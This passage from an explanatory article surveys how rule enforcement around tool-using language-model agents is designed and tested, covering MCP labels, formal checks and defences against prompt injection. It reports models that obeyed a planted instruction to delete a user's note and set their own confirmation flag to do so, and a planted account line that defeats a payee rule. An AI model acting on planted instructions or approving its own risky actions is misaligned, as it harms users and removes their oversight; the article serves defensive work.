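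The privacy rule concerns data flow. It works like the confidentiality policy in FIDES, with an event's attendees as the permitted readers, so no model has to judge whether an appointment's title sounds sensitive. The other rule concerns the order of calls.

Neither rule means quite the same as its requirement. One omits "essential", so the agent could send the colleague irrelevant details of another meeting they both attend. The other replaces "promptly" with an order of calls and sets no time limit.

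Read strictly, the privacy rule is also too strong. The agent proposed 3 pm because a private appointment filled the old slot, so the new time derives from private data, and the rule would block the email that the other rule requires. Doshi and colleagues let users confirm privacy labels, and the user's "yes" to the move could count as permission to share the new time, but a developer has to write that exception.

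The rule also checks only send_email. If the agent used update_event to write the reason for the change into the meeting's description, the colleague could read it in a shared calendar.

### Block, require, allow, confirm

Doshi and colleagues sort the enforceable rules into four kinds. The last column applies them to the mail assistant.

| Kind | Calendar agent | Mail assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Block | Private data may not flow into send_email | Invoices may not go to anyone outside their list of readers |
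| Require | After each update, one email per attendee | A draft goes to the user before any overview goes out |
| Allow | The first notification to each attendee needs no confirmation | Mail to a recipient the user named needs no confirmation |
| Confirm | The user decides whether an email may include private information | The user approves a recipient found in a note |

In the proposed design, a program outside the agent intercepts every call and applies the rules. Developers can choose how strict to be. They could block send_email whenever the agent has called list_events, hide unrelated events before the model writes the email, or ask for confirmation only when a recipient is outside the company.

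The strictest option conflicts with the notification rule. The agent has to list events to find a clash, and under the strictest option it may not send emails after doing so. The notification rule requires it to send emails once it has moved the meeting. Each rule is sensible alone, but no run that resolves a clash can satisfy both.

A "require" rule is harder to enforce than a "block" rule because the agent may never make the required call, leaving the harness nothing to intercept. After a meeting is moved, the harness could refuse all other calls until the notification emails have gone out, or send a standard notice itself. Before allowing the move, it would also have to check that the emails will be permitted, since otherwise the meeting could be moved without anyone being notified.

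Even then, the agent may not know whether a call took effect. If send_email times out, the agent can't tell whether the message went out. Trying again may send a duplicate, and giving up may leave an attendee uninformed. Trofimov and Novikov (2026) list eight such problems in *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail*. To rule out duplicates, for example, a tool has to recognize repeated requests.

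A "confirm" rule works only if a person is asked. In *When Neither Side Confirms*, Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026) examined 41 open-source host applications and agent toolkits and found that 32 have no approval step by default. Some tools instead accept a confirmation flag that the model can set itself. In tests with a planted instruction to delete one of the user's notes, models set the flag in 127 of 169 attempts, although the instruction didn't mention the flag. The harness therefore has to receive approvals through a channel the model can't write to.

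### Labels for the Model Context Protocol

The rules depend on labels, and many agents get their tools from outside suppliers through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common interface for listing and calling tools. MCP lets a supplier attach four optional hints to a tool, none of which covers confidentiality. The hints cover whether the tool only reads, whether its changes are destructive, whether repeating a call is safe, and whether it reaches outside systems.

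Doshi and colleagues would replace the hints with required tags that cover at least what the tool can do, whether its data is confidential, and whether its output is trustworthy. The harness could then block any data tagged "private" from reaching a tool tagged "external write". A tag can also be "unsure", which would trigger a request for confirmation.

The calendar agent needs tags on individual events, because list_events returns the medical appointment and the work meeting together. But MCP's hints describe whole tools. In March 2026, the protocol's maintainers wrote on their blog (Model Context Protocol, 2026) that a new interest group would also consider labels on tool results. GitHub and OpenAI had co-written a draft proposal for trust and sensitivity labels. The maintainers also warned that a tool can delete files even if its supplier marks it as read-only, and that hard guarantees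 need network controls or sandboxing.

Many suppliers don't provide even the existing hints. *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains* (2026) found no hints on 58.8% of 2,766 tools. Of the 194 servers that offered any tools, 72 provided hints for all of them and 122 provided hints for none.

Yao and colleagues' data suggest how missing and false labels would affect enforcement. The researchers paired a sample of destructive tools with 25 applications, and in 60.7% of the pairs, weighted to represent the registry, the tool could run without any enforced approval. That share would fall to 5.4% if every application asked the user unless a tool's hints marked it as safe. In the remaining pairs, the supplier had marked a destructive tool as safe. Missing labels would mostly take up users' time, because applications would ask about harmless tools more often. For those that the researchers'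 filter had flagged as possibly destructive, the share of pairs in which the user is asked would rise from 32.5% to 82.6%.

Doshi and colleagues suggest that companies accept labels only from trusted vendors or require certification, and they hope that software can eventually check some labels against the code. *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers* (2026) recommends checking that a tool's description matches its code before a model sees the description.

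### What the Alloy check established

To test the idea, Doshi and colleagues described their extended protocol in Alloy, a modelling language based on first-order logic. Alloy's analyser searches every run up to a set size for one that breaks a stated property. The model contains execution steps, tools and messages, with labels for confidentiality and integrity. One property, private_leak, is true if private data reaches a tool that isn't authorized to receive it. The policies require user confirmation and declassification at certain points.

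The analyser quickly found counterexamples without the policies, such as private data in an external email. After the policies were added, it found no violation within the bound, but it still found safe runs in which the agent creates an event, moves it and notifies the participants. The search for safe runs matters because a policy that blocked every call would also prevent every leak.

All of this happened in a model, without a language model choosing the calls or a real calendar supplying the labels. Doshi and colleagues report no attack success rate or task completion rate. They left to future work both the program that would intercept real tool calls and measurements of how often it would interrupt users.

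The check was also limited to runs up to a certain length, which the paper doesn't state. In the mail assistant, Monday's leak takes three tool calls: search_docs for the billing document, search_docs for the invoices, and send_email. Friday's takes five, because save_note and recall_notes come in between. Suppose the policy tracks labels within a session but loses them when the assistant saves a note. An analyst who searched only runs of up to four calls would find no leak and might conclude that the policy works. Louck's check of the memory monitor avoided this limit by testing single steps from every safe state.

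A longer search wouldn't reveal a hazard that no rule covers. Doshi and colleagues mention that their agent could move a high-priority meeting by mistake, but neither of their rules forbids it. If the agent moved a board meeting, told every attendee and leaked nothing, the run would satisfy both rules. Their version of STPA goes from losses to harmful behaviour without the usual table of unsafe commands. Asking when a call to update_event would be harmful might have produced a third rule.

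### Do rules about order work on real agents?

Other projects have tested rule enforcement on running agents, but they start from a company's written policy instead of an STPA. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents Agent-C, which checks each tool call against rules about earlier ones. For example, a shop's customer service agent may open an order only if it has already looked up the customer successfully and that customer owns the order. Agent-C translates the rules into logic and uses a solver to test the proposed call. If the call breaks a rule, the model has to generate another.

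On retail and airline tasks, every run conformed to the rules:

| Model | Runs that conform, without and with Agent-C | Tasks completed, without and with Agent-C |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 77.4% → 100% | 71.8% → 75.2% |
| GPT-5 | 83.7% → 100% | 66.1% → 70.6% |

The 100% follows from the design, since Agent-C never runs a call that breaks a written rule. The gain in completed tasks comes partly from the scoring, which counts a task only if the agent also complied with the policy. The agents could evidently still do their work under the rules.

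Writing such rules is error-prone. In *NOMOS*, Yu, Kim and Choi (2026) had a language model extract rules from the written policies of a simulated airline and a simulated retailer, then checked each rule against the list of tools. They found defects in 37% of the 79 candidate rules for the airline and 13% of the 53 for the retailer. For instance, the clause "authenticate the user before any action" became a rule that also blocked the two tools that perform authentication, so no conversation could start.

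After repairs, the rules cut the share of state-changing calls that violated the encoded policy from 66.3% to 2.6% for the airline and from 30.8% to 6.9% for the retailer. But the repair step checks for deadlocks one rule at a time. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that two rules can each pass this check and still block each other, as the strict versions of the calendar agent's rules do.

Some errors in rules appear only when the rules are applied. In a telecoms test, a policy required the agent to check that a bill was overdue before requesting payment. The rule extracted from it instead prohibited payment requests while a bill was overdue. Yu and colleagues found the mistake by replaying old conversations, in which the rule would have blocked 47 of 49 legitimate requests. A company could test rules from an STPA the same way.

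Replays need good records, however. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues, 2026) applied five general rules to recorded AgentDojo runs. Each rule requires approval before a type of risky action. The rules flagged 70.1% of successful attacks and 29.3% of harmless runs. In AgentDojo the user speaks only at the start and never gets a chance to approve anything, so the rules flagged every risky action, whatever had come before it. The records also lack timestamps, so a requirement to notify people "promptly" can't be tested on them.

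A more specific rule allowed bank transfers only to payees already in the account data. Compared with flagging every transfer, it reduced false alarms on harmless banking runs from 44% to 24%, but detection also fell from 79.2% to 70.0%. A single planted line that resembled an account record would have defeated the rule in 94% of the runs it flagged. Accepting only payees returned by the agent's own lookups closed this gap without reducing detection.

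### Rules derived from the user's request

The rules described so far stay the same whatever the user asks. *Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation* (Shavit, 2026) derives new rules for each request. Before the agent reads any outside content, a language model turns the request and the list of tools into an intent graph. Each node specifies a goal, the tools allowed for it, and limits on their arguments, and each arrow means one goal must come before another. Ordinary code then checks every tool call against the graph.

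Shavit replayed recorded AgentDojo runs of a 2024 version of GPT-4o and compared the parts of the graph. The flagged tasks include the blocked ones, and the other flagged tasks would go to review.

| What the code checks | Attacks that succeed | Harmless tasks flagged | Harmless tasks blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 45.7% | – | – |
| Tools | 10.2% | 16.2% | 16.2% |
| Tools and arguments | 5.5% | 32.9% | 16.2% |
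| Tools and order | 8.1% | 28.5% | 28.5% |
| All three | 3.3% | 40.4% | 31.1% |

The list of tools provides most of the protection. Adding the order check to the other two stops another 2.2% of attacks but blocks another 14.9% of harmless tasks. This doesn't contradict Kamath and colleagues' results, because their order rules come from a fixed company policy, whereas Shavit's model has to predict the right order for each new request. Agents often have a good reason to work in a different order.

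With the tool and argument checks in place, letting the agent freely read the user's own data cut the share of blocked tasks to 8.8%. By Shavit's count, this change let no additional attack reach its harmful step.

These figures rest on the assumption that an agent gives up after being blocked, and they are for an old model. In a live pilot with GPT-5.2, none of 20 attacks succeeded even without a defence, so the pilot couldn't test the graph's benefit. AgentDojo comes with a simpler filter, in which a model chooses the relevant tools before the agent starts. In live runs with this filter, 6.5% of attacks succeeded, and the number of completed tasks didn't fall.

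An intent graph could stop the mail assistant from sending an unreviewed draft. If the user asks only for an overview to check, the graph needn't include send_email, and the code would block the message. The graph would probably miss the calendar agent's leak, because notifying the colleague is part of that task and the request doesn't determine the wording of the email. In Shavit's graphs, 61% of the goals had no limits on arguments. The privacy rule would catch the leak if the appointment has the right label.

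### Can a language model do the hazard analysis?

STPA takes expert time, so researchers have tried using language models for part of it. In an early case study, *Safety Analysis in the Era of Large Language Models*, Qi, Zhao and colleagues (2023) asked ChatGPT to analyse an automatic emergency brake and a system for managing electricity demand, both of which human experts had already analysed.

When the researchers asked for the whole analysis at once, ChatGPT missed some of the unsafe control actions that experts had identified. When they went step by step, it found all of them and some new ones. It did best when experts reviewed each answer before asking the next question, but that took the most time and skill. Models have improved greatly since then. The study stopped at unsafe control actions, before the step in which an analyst writes requirements.

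*Who Analyses the Analyser?* (July 2026) describes a tool that relies less on the model being thorough. The tool creates an empty slot for every combination of controller, command and category of unsafe action. The model must fill each slot or explain why that combination doesn't apply, so it can't silently skip a category.

The results still depend heavily on the model. With identical settings, the average number of unsafe control actions listed per system ranged from 45 to 183 across five models. When the tool was used to analyse its own design, a strong pair of models raised all eight of the paper's principles for governing such tools, while a weaker pair raised three.

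The paper treats this as evidence that a good model can derive the principles from the design, but the models' instructions already contained those principles. A run without those instructions is better evidence. The weaker pair raised six of the eight principles in that run, though the average over three such runs was 4.7. The scoring used a keyword search, so a match doesn't show that the analysis was sound.

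The experiments cost tens of dollars in total, but no safety engineers have independently scored the output. A company that used the tool would still have to decide which of up to 183 unsafe control actions need a rule, then write and test each rule.
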